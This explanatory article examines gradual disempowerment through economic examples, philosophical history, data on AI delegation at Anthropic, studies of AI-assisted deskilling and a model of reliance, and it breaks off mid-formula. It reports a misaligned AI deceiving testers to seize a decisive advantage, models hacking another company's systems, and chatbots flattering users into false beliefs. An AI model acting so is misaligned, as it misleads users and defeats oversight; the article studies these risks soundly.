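# Gradual disempowerment: whether AI systems will go on serving human ends

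## Human agency, tools and the fear of a slow loss of control

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) to name a danger that most earlier work on AI risk had passed over. That work dealt mainly with deliberate misuse of AI and with sudden takeover by machines that turn against their makers, but gradual disempowerment could happen without either.

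CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* uses a made-up company, Hammer Co., to show how people could slowly lose control. Hammer Co. employs line workers, managers, and staff for supply, marketing, sales and accounts. A technology company brings out robots and software that do all of these jobs faster and for less money. The head of Hammer Co. has known the workers' families for years and would like to keep the workers. But a rival buys the machines and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so Hammer Co. must do the same or close.

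In the CBS version everyone goes at once. The loss is easier to see when the change takes several years. Software starts forecasting demand for steel because it does this better than the purchasing manager. Later it places the orders too, since a person who confirms every forecast adds a day and almost never changes anything. Then it negotiates with the suppliers' software, sets prices in competition with the rival's software and drafts the yearly plan. The head of the firm reads the plan, finds no mistake she can name, and signs it. Each step has a good reason, and refusing any of them would cost the firm money. By the end, nobody at Hammer Co. decides what it buys, makes or charges, although nobody proposed this arrangement.

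Hammer Co. still makes hammers for people to use. The central question about gradual disempowerment is whether tools will go on serving people when people no longer run them.

### Three roles a person can have towards a tool

A person can be a tool's beneficiary, whose ends it serves; its operator, who directs it; or its material, the thing it works on. A cyclist is both beneficiary and operator of the bicycle. A patient having an X-ray is the machine's beneficiary and material, while a radiographer operates it. A gambler operates a slot machine but is also its material, because it works on the gambler's attention and savings, and the casino is the beneficiary.

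People can keep one of these roles and lose the others. The passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination and remains the beneficiary, though no human operates the car, and few passengers will mind. The former taxi driver has lost the operator's role and its wage. At Hammer Co. the customers are still beneficiaries, the head of the firm keeps an operator's title but has little left to do, and the former workers have no role except as customers, if they still have money.

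People can therefore stop operating a system without ceasing to be the ones it is meant to serve. The fear of gradual disempowerment requires a further premise, that people will continue to benefit from the systems around them in the long run only if those systems also depend on them for something. Kulveit and colleagues defend a version of this premise, arguing that economies and states have served people largely because they could not run without human work and thought. Someone who rejects the premise can accept every step of the Hammer Co. story and see it as ordinary progress.

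### Agency, influence, control and welfare

Four words that everyday speech treats as near neighbours have to stay apart here.

- **Agency** is the capacity to form aims, choose among real options and change what happens by doing so. A single person can have it, and so can a group such as a parliament or a trade union, though measuring a group's agency is harder.
- **Influence** is the difference that someone's actions make to an outcome. If the outcome would have been the same whatever they did, they had none.
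- **Control** asks for more than influence. Someone who controls an outcome can bring it to where they want it, and can correct it when it drifts.
- **Welfare** is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, in health, comfort, company and whatever else makes a life good.

People can have welfare, influence, control or agency while lacking one of the others. A prisoner with a warm cell and a good doctor has a fair amount of welfare but no control over when the door opens. A figurehead monarch signs every law but has no influence, because the laws would be the same with any other signature on them. Depositors in a bank run have influence without control, because each withdraws money out of caution and together they destroy a bank that all of them wanted to survive. A dam keeper who opens the gates according to a fixed table controls the water level but exercises little agency, because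 somebody else chose the aim and the table leaves the keeper nothing to choose. A political prisoner on hunger strike exercises agency but suffers a large loss of welfare.

The distinctions matter because incomes and life expectancy mostly measure welfare, and they could keep rising while people's influence and control fall. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but their share of influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. The prisoner's case suggests how the first might lead to the second. His comfort depends on the goodwill and budget of people he cannot influence, and if either runs out, he has no way to get it back.

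People can delegate without being disempowered. Someone who hires a good lawyer gives up control over the wording of a contract but gains control over whether it holds, which matters more. The client can also dismiss the lawyer, find another, or get a second opinion. The head of Hammer Co. has the legal right to switch her software off, but she can't realistically use it, because the people who knew how to buy steel have left and the firm would lose to its rival within months.

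### AI agents and alignment

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and works out for itself what actions to take to reach it, such as running programs, sending messages or steering a car. Most current agents build on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide agency into seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, estimating what each possible action would bring, choosing among them, planning ahead, learning from error, and doing all of this more or less without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, and none requires the system to be conscious. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when it detects dust has most of these capacities only to a low degree, but it is still a modest kind of agent. A program that only sorts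 photographs into categories is not normally considered an agent, because it takes no action beyond the sorting.

Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people set most of the end goals and AI agents are free to choose sub-goals and plans. That freedom makes the agents useful. A driverless car, for example, has no time to consult anyone when it must avoid a collision in a fraction of a second. But this freedom also reduces human control, because a person who could supervise every step might as well do the task themselves.

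Ends and means are hard to separate clearly. Suppose the head of Hammer Co. tells an AI agent to cut purchasing costs by a tenth. The agent must decide which suppliers lose their contracts, how long customers wait and how much spare stock the firm keeps in case of a bad winter. She sees these decisions as means, but a supplier who goes bankrupt would not, and she might not either if she had looked at them. When people set only the overall goal, they leave the system to choose many other goals as well.

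Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. They apply the word both to single AI systems and to large social systems such as an economy, and they leave open whether a system that is aligned in this sense is also just. Technical alignment research is mostly about whether a single AI system does what its designer or user intended, or has learned to pursue something else that happened to score well in training.

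Aligning each AI system with its user would not settle how society as a whole fares. If every job applicant had an agent that wrote and sent a thousand excellent applications, every employer would need an agent to reject most of them. Each agent would do exactly what its owner asked, yet applicants and employers might all end up worse off than when people wrote ten letters and somebody read them. No applicant could escape this by going back to ten letters while the others kept sending a thousand. Alignment with users also leaves open how much each user counts, since an applicant who could not afford an agent would be unable to send a thousand applications.

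Well-aligned agents might, however, warn their owners of the trap and help them agree on a way out, such as a common limit on applications. This could well work in a small labour market with a few large employers. An agreement among millions of parties, some of whom gain from breaking it, would need enforcement as well as good advice. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient, which leaves open whether they are necessary.

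### Gradual and abrupt loss of control

In the abrupt scenario, a misaligned AI system, one with aims its makers did not intend, behaves well while it is weak and may deceive the people who test it. Once it is strong enough, it quickly gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can stop it. People lose control against their will, at a time that survivors could identify.

Gradual disempowerment has no single date on which people lose control. People and organisations hand over work to AI systems themselves, each for reasons that make sense in their own position, and the systems can obey them throughout. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks the abilities of AI-driven robots, puts this risk at the top of his list. He told CBS News that AI could take over the world "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". "Gradual" refers to the size of the steps, which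 could still come quickly.

News from September 2026 contains a small instance of each pattern. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary recalls that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That belongs with the abrupt scenario, though it fell far short of a takeover, because the models did something that outsiders had every reason to resist. Her main story fits the gradual pattern. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had let its model Claude take the lead in a quarter of its AI research because the model was good at it.

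The two dangers need different defences. Tests for deception or dangerous abilities are designed to catch a system that will misbehave, so they would find nothing wrong at Hammer Co. To guard against a slow loss of control, Kulveit and colleagues call for work on estimating how much influence people have already lost and on protecting what remains. A slow loss could also make a sudden takeover easier, because a hostile AI would have much less left to seize in a society that had already handed its factories, payments and police to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues think the slow path could also end as badly as the fast one. They class a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even if it stops short of extinction.

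### How much work people had delegated by late 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises, on a scale Anthropic borrowed from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The method calls for some caution. As the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the grades.

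Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and passed about 50 of those on to people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. With that much output, people have to supervise by sampling it or trusting another program's summary. They also have a standing reason to supervise less, because 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a human, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

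Other evidence shows that people still control the larger choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 programming sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that in a typical session people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Outsiders can verify only part of METR's findings. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses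 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

Anthropic is also an unusual employer. It builds, uses and sells AI agents, and in the autumn of 2026 it was preparing to list its shares, so it had an interest in impressive numbers. Wilmers and colleagues warn that much of what the company does cannot be copied across the economy, as NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes. The company's figures are better evidence of how fast delegation can advance where there are few obstacles than of how far it has advanced in hospitals, ministries or factories.

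## When people start to serve their tools

The worry that people might end up working for their tools is much older than AI. It covers four different situations:

- **Adapted habits:** people change how they act to suit a tool, as typists learned an awkward arrangement of keys.
- **Adapted aims:** people come to want whatever the tool is good at providing.
- **Fixed aims:** a machine keeps working towards a goal that somebody set once and nobody revises.
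- **Self-multiplication:** machines build, power and repair more machines without human work.

People can come to serve their tools to different degrees. Typists still operate their machines for their own ends, but machines that multiply without people could run without operators, and perhaps without benefiting anyone.

### Adapted habits and adapted aims

Henry David Thoreau complained in *Walden* (1854), his account of living in a cabin in Massachusetts, that "men have become the tools of their tools". According to the Walden Woods Project's *Henry David Thoreau Quotations*, he had written the same words in his journal on 14 July 1845, ten days after he moved in. His example was a man who once picked fruit when he was hungry but had become a farmer, with a house, a barn and herds to look after, and could no longer leave them.

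Thoreau backed this up with arithmetic. The railway fare to Fitchburg, thirty miles off, was ninety cents, and labourers on that line had earned sixty cents a day. A labourer on that wage had to work a day and a half for his ticket, while a walker could arrive the same evening. Thoreau counted the time spent earning the money for a tool as part of the time the tool takes. The method is sound, but it clearly favours the train where a ticket costs only an hour's pay.

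Thoreau thought that inventions distract people from asking what the inventions are for. He called them "improved means to an unimproved end". His example was a telegraph from Maine to Texas, when people in the two states might have nothing important to tell each other.

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, argued that the means can change the end. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People who want to get about can come to want a car, and then motorways and everything else that cars need. American high-school pupils spent much of their time practising for multiple-choice entrance exams that a computer could score. An official of the testing organisation said teachers feared that schools would stop requiring writing if the exams did not test it.

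Winner drew heavily on the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose book *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954. Ellul used the word "technique" for all the methods that people adopt for their efficiency. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg counts him among the theorists who argue that technology isn't neutral because the tools people use shape their way of life. In Ellul's account, people assume they already know their ends, such as happiness or justice, and stop discussing them. They then compare methods and adopt the most efficient one. Ellul concluded that this isn't really choosing, because a machine could make the same selection.

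But someone has to choose how to measure efficiency. A hospital can measure it by how many patients it treats per hour or by how many are still well a year later. Ellul could answer that institutions choose whatever their instruments already measure, as American schools did with exam scores. His claim would then be an empirical one about how often that happens. Winner suggests testing it by checking how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending follows each pattern, but he does not carry out the test.

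A change of aims can also be a gain, as when someone takes up the piano for company and comes to love fugues. The exam case is worse because pupils, parents and teachers still wanted children to learn to write, and the exams drew effort away from it. Winner says the needs that technology creates are not autonomous, because the system that meets them also helped to produce them, but he refuses to call them false.

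### Fixed aims

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described almost the opposite fault, in which people's wishes change but the machine keeps working towards the old goal. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He started from checkers programs that adjusted their strategy using records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. The goal of winning stayed the same, but the programmer could no longer foresee how the program would pursue it.

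Wiener argued that because machines act faster than people, people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. An off switch is then little use, because nobody knows when to press it. Wiener compared this to a patient with healthy muscles who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. Wiener concluded that people who start such a machine must be sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

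His example is a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example fits his argument about speed rather badly, since six months gave the owner plenty of time to check his stock. The owner failed because he didn't look. People can fail to revise a goal because they lack the time, because they don't pay attention, or because changing it would cost too much, as the head of Hammer Co. found.

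Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but the more intelligent the slave, the more he can influence his owner, as educated Greek slaves in Rome must often have done. The comparison is imperfect, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him. A clever machine will influence its owner in unwelcome ways only if its goal differs from the owner's.

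### Machines that multiply

The idea of self-multiplying machines goes back to Samuel Butler, an English writer who read Darwin while farming sheep in New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he argued that people were building their own successors as masters of the Earth. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would treat people kindly, because they would need people to build, feed and mend them, and that people would probably be better off that way. Comfort might not make up for the loss of mastery, however.

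Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) grew out of the letter. In a preface, he recalls that he also wrote a second article treating machines from a different point of view. The novel presents two views as well. In the chapters called "The Book of the Machines", an imaginary scholar considers the objection that machines can't reproduce because humans have to make them. He replies that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, but nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. Another scholar objects that machines are only extra limbs, so a man with a spade has a longer arm.

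The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan used the same image in *Understanding Media* (1964). He called people the sex organs of the machine world because they help machines reproduce, as bees help plants, and he added that people get wealth in return.

Machines multiply with help from people, as clover does with help from bees, but clover would die out if its bees did. As long as machines need people to make them, people keep some power over them. Butler wrote that machines depended entirely on people for the survival of their kind until they developed reproductive organs of their own, and that people had every interest in helping them develop these.

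### Butler's argument, premise by premise

Without the jokes, the argument of the letter runs as follows.

1. Machines develop under selection.
2. People tend whatever machines pay best.
3. So machines can come to direct human effort without having any intention.

Selection requires that designs vary, that makers copy them, and that some are copied more than others. Machines meet all three conditions. Butler found a vestigial organ on the tobacco pipe, a little knob under the bowl that had once been a broad foot to keep the heat off the table. Engineers, unlike animal evolution, can plan ahead and borrow parts from unrelated designs, but this only speeds up the process, because buyers still decide which designs survive.

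Butler thought buyers select machines for their usefulness to people. If so, selection should produce better and better servants, much as breeders have produced friendly dogs. The premise supports his conclusion only if a machine can be useful to its buyer and bad for other people, as a slot machine is. Sellers can also influence what buyers want. Winner describes power companies that advertised luxury appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis. But he accepts that the market has substantially influenced which inventions appeared, so demand does select machines even if sellers help shape it.

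The second premise holds best where owners compete, as Hammer Co. and its rival do, and fails where law or custom interferes. Governments banned lead in petrol although it was a cheap way to make engines run well, and people still keep sailing boats because they enjoy them. Butler also feared that more and more people would spend their whole lives tending machines. Instead, working hours have fallen, from commonly sixty a week for factory workers in his day to about forty for full-time workers in rich countries now. Paid hours leave out some of the effort involved in using machines, such as driving to work, but people have clearly taken part of the gain from machinery as free time.

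Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "direct" means. A river directs human effort in a weak sense, because people build towns along its banks, dredge it and bridge it. Machines direct effort in a stronger sense, because makers keep producing the versions that attract the most money and work. That is enough for Butler's third step, which doesn't require machines to intend anything.

Butler wants a stronger conclusion, that machines will one day hold real power over the world. This requires another premise, that people will lose the ability to stop tending machines. He supports it by challenging his readers to destroy every machine at once. If they find this impossible, he argues, their servitude has already begun. But Londoners could not destroy their sewers either, and this shows only that they depend on sewers. Dependence becomes something like servitude when people can no longer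 change or replace a thing that serves them badly.

### The objection that a tool has no ends

One could object that people can't serve their tools, since tools seem to have no wants. On this view, someone who tends a loom all day is serving the mill's owner, and talk of serving machines hides who profits. The objection is right about much of what Thoreau and Butler saw. Thoreau partly made it himself when he wrote that a few people would ride on the railway and the rest would be run over.

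Defenders of the idea can reply that selection is enough. Wild wheat scatters its grain when it ripens. Early farmers gathered more grain from the ears that held on to it, and sowed some of it the next year. Over many generations this produced a plant that can hardly seed itself, and people took over the work of sowing, weeding and guarding it. Wheat has no wishes and no owner planned this, but the varieties that yielded well when tended spread across the world, and people put a great deal of labour into growing them.

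People can also end up serving a goal written into a machine. Suppose the head of Hammer Co. retires and leaves her cost-cutting AI agent running. The agent still changes suppliers and turns down requests to reach its target, and it needs no feelings to do so. Staff who spend their day answering its queries are working towards a goal that perhaps no person holds any more.

"Serve" is still partly a figure of speech, because neither reply shows that the tool gains anything from the work. But the replies do show that people can put their effort into an outcome nobody chose, which is enough for gradual disempowerment. The objection also doesn't fit every case, because the owner doesn't always profit: Wiener's bottle maker owned the factory that ruined him.

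### Wheat, cars, corporations and AI agents

Wheat shows that the grades do not have to come in order. Farmers arranged their year around wheat and came to want land, granaries and walls, so they adapted both their habits and their aims to it, even though wheat had no fixed aim. They depended on it more and more, but domestic wheat also came to depend on them, because it lost the wild plant's ability to spread without people.

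The car's deepest effect was on the city. Once builders put homes and shops far apart because residents could drive, a family needed a car to buy bread. Voters who might have liked shorter journeys then asked for wider roads. There are also small examples of fixed aims, such as traffic lights timed for fast-moving cars before a school opened at the junction, but an official can reset those. Nordmann observes that current discussions of autonomous vehicles are about who bears responsibility, whereas Winner's book was about how technology limits human freedom. Cities had already adapted to the car when every car had a human driver.

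A corporation is the hardest case because it consists of people. Winner lists ways that large organisations, public and private, come to control what is supposed to control them. They dominate their markets, influence their regulators, create the needs they serve, look for a new mission when the old one ends and find crises that justify growth. NASA, for example, had to find new projects after the Moon landings, and Winner thinks the underlying argument was always that the team must stay together.

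A simpler explanation is that managers and engineers wanted to keep their jobs. Winner answers that it hardly matters who they are, since any intelligent person in their position would have to make much the same decisions. This describes many firms well enough, since a manager who stops pursuing growth may soon lose the job, but it is too strong as a general rule because new owners and new laws do change what organisations pursue. Corporations can also outlive their founders and set up subsidiaries, which looks like self-multiplication. So far they have needed people to do all of this, and those people could refuse, resign or go on strike.

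Earlier technology had already led people to adapt their habits and aims on a large scale. Fixed aims also existed, but mostly in simple devices such as thermostats, or in organisations whose staff could question them. A thermostat can only switch the heating on and off, whereas an AI purchasing agent can find new suppliers, renegotiate contracts and change its plans when something blocks them. A mistaken or outdated goal can therefore affect many more decisions before anyone notices. Agents can also change people's habits, as earlier technology did. If agents stand idle until a human answers, staff have a reason to fit their day around them.

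AI systems that could reproduce themselves would be the largest break with the past, and so far they can do only part of this. Copying a program takes minutes, but each copy needs a computer to run on, and people still mine the metals, build the chip factories and repair the power lines. Butler pointed out in 1863 that machines were already helping to make machines. AI has now begun to help design its successors as well, since Claude takes part in Anthropic's research.

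## Personal judgement and skill under reliance on AI

When a tool changes what people want, they may not notice, because the new want feels like their own. An outsider could see the motorways that came with cars and the practice papers that came with exams, but there is much less to see when a woman asks a chatbot whether her husband is lying to her and what she should text him. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often such conversations could weaken a person's own judgement. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

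### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that any of these conditions holds:

1. The person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate.
2. Their value judgements are not true to their own values.
3. Their actions, or actions that others take for them, do not fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. She might know the facts but come under pressure, without noticing it, to rank economic needs above the forest. Or she might know the forest and care about it but, being short of time, have the AI draft a public comment that fails to express what she thinks. Each of these problems could also lead her to defend land she would rather see built on.

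"Situational" means that the definition takes a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is not situationally disempowered. Someone could therefore avoid situational disempowerment in a society where human choices no longer changed anything. Sharma and colleagues accept this and note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Their concept covers one part of agency, whether a person's aims and choices are their own.

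Nearly all technology changes what people do, so a change in behaviour is not enough to count as disempowerment. Losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what she values or to act on those values. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where she is and gets where she wants to go. People can also defer to others without harm, as children do to their parents and patients to their doctors. Deference becomes a problem when it leads people to false beliefs, values that are not their own or actions they would not stand behind.

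The second condition is the hardest to apply. Suppose a man who has never thought about farm animals spends an evening discussing pigs with a chatbot, and gives up pork. He may have discovered something he valued all along, or the chatbot may have replaced his judgement with its own. Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that supplies its own can disempower people even when the intention is good. They don't offer a way to tell the two cases apart from outside. One could ask whether the man would still approve of the change after learning how it came about, but the answer might take months, and a researcher usually has only the transcript.

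### What 1.5 million conversations contained

For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not this happened. Their sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarised groups of similar conversations for the researchers.

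| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

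The last column also covers conversations with only moderate potential. It includes people who sent AI-written messages and regretted it, some of whom said "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. These figures could be too low, because someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

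About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in a mental health crisis. Distortion was more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the AI, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority, though vulnerability is not itself disempowerment. Some users asked the AI whether to shower or eat first.

The rate varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did around 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to those about people's private lives.

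In the conversations that distorted users' view of reality, the AI agreed too warmly with what users already suspected, and they built on each confirmation. This was far more common than inventing facts, which the AI seldom did. The most common subject was what other people secretly thought or felt. In the conversations about values, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and the AI passed judgement on their partners and relatives. Users rarely disputed these judgements. In the conversations about actions, users asked for complete scripts, and the AI gave some of them romantic messages with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them.

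Some kinds of disempowerment potential are stronger evidence of harm than others. An AI that confirms a persecution delusion has done something wrong even if the user dismisses what it says. But many people would welcome an AI's help with a difficult message, as they once welcomed a friend's. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who control a patient's medicines and much of what the patient knows about an illness. Doctors therefore have the potential to disempower patients, but most patients are better off for seeing one.

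The rates are also less exact than they look. In tests against human raters, more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of the human grade. But the scale has only four levels, and a model that graded every moderate case as severe would still be within one level. Grading errors also matter more when the events are rare. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the figure for severe reality distortion. Opus 4.5 may also share blind spots with the Claude model that wrote most of the answers it was grading. Sharma and colleagues say that the method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

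The data come from one company's service, and people use other assistants differently. An app sold as a companion would presumably have far more of the intimate conversations in which distortion is common. The study also counted conversations rather than people. If severe reality distortion occurred at random, someone with a thousand conversations a year would have about an even chance of experiencing it. The cases are probably concentrated among fewer users, who would experience it repeatedly. The study also doesn't compare AI with people. Friends and internet forums can distort someone's view too, for example by telling them that their ex is a narcissist, but nobody has graded a million of those conversations on the same scale.

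### Rising rates and warm ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most steeply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise took months, so the releases can't explain all of it.

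Personal subjects became more common in the sample, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects doesn't fully explain the trend. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people who left ratings may have changed. As the models improved, fewer users would have had failed code to complain about, and personal conversations would have made up more of the ratings even if the conversations themselves hadn't changed. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that AI was disempowering more people.

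Users gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to the average conversation, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average where there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. It fell below average only where users had acted on the AI's words or values and shown signs of regret. People seem to dislike the result once they recognise it, but they often don't recognise that they have adopted a false belief.

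Developers train chatbots partly with programs that predict which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one such program on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into a disempowering answer. Picking the answers it scored highest left the rate of disempowering answers roughly unchanged, so the ordinary training method neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

### Trials of skill with and without AI

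A person can leave a conversation with true beliefs and a message she stands by, but be less able to write the next message herself. Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using something outside the head, such as a note or a calculator, to reduce mental effort. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. Beginners who rely on the tool may never acquire the skill.

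*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both groups did the same three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the other group. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

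Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this first experiment. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI helped weak participants reach that threshold. The second experiment replaced this criterion with a test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%, and a clear difference in skipping, 8% against 1%.

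The effect is probably real, since it appeared three times, but how to interpret it is less certain. By the final problems, the control group had practised on a dozen fractions while many of the others had copied answers, so part of the result is due to practice. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing their helper, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The sessions took about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day or grown over a year of daily use.

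How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people with no AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more diligent to begin with. But Liu and colleagues mention a trial by Bastani and others (2025) that found a similar pattern. GPT-4 made high-school pupils worse at mathematics once they had to work alone, but a version designed to tutor them prevented part of the harm.

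Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them had an AI assistant while they wrote two pieces of code with Trio, and then everyone took a quiz. The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The difference is fairly large, about 0.74 standard deviations according to Engineer's Codex. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could have been due to chance.

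The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is much of what a person has to do when an AI writes the code. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, notes that the participants who showed stronger mastery had asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions. The trial covered one library in a single session, and the quiz measured only what people had learned by the end of it, so an engineer who works with Trio for a year might catch up.

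Evidence from offices is weaker. Lee and others (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. But people aren't good judges of their own thinking. Less effort also isn't always a loss, since someone who spends less of it on wording a routine email may think harder about something else.

### Two studies of doctors

Colonoscopy is a better test of lost skill, because the doctors were already trained and the outcome matters to patients. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

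Budzyń and others (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations beforehand and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If AI caused the drop, the doctors had lost about a fifth of their detection rate within three months. But the study was not a randomised trial, so differences in the patients or the season may have contributed to the drop.

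*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors' detection rate for polyps of at least five millimetres was practically unchanged over the three periods, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors still improved while using AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss once it was removed.

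The Norwegian result makes it less likely that a drop as large as the Polish one is general, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Among experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase. The AI hardly helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it, which could explain why they kept their skill.

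Together, the studies support the modest claim that beginners learn less from an exercise if an AI does it for them. Evidence that AI takes skills away from people who already have them is thin and inconsistent so far.

### A model of growing reliance

The trials observe people for minutes or months. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses mathematics to examine what could happen over a longer relationship with an AI. Oberman argues that people who can ignore any single answer may still, over time, lose the ability to do without the AI's advice. This challenges an old proposal in AI safety, which is to keep a powerful AI in a "box" where it can only answer questions, so that people are safe because they can always ignore the answers. A driver, for example, might check every route at first, stop checking because the directions are usually right, and a year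 later be unable to find the way alone.

The model represents reliance as a number, ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the AI advises with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to a simple rule:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

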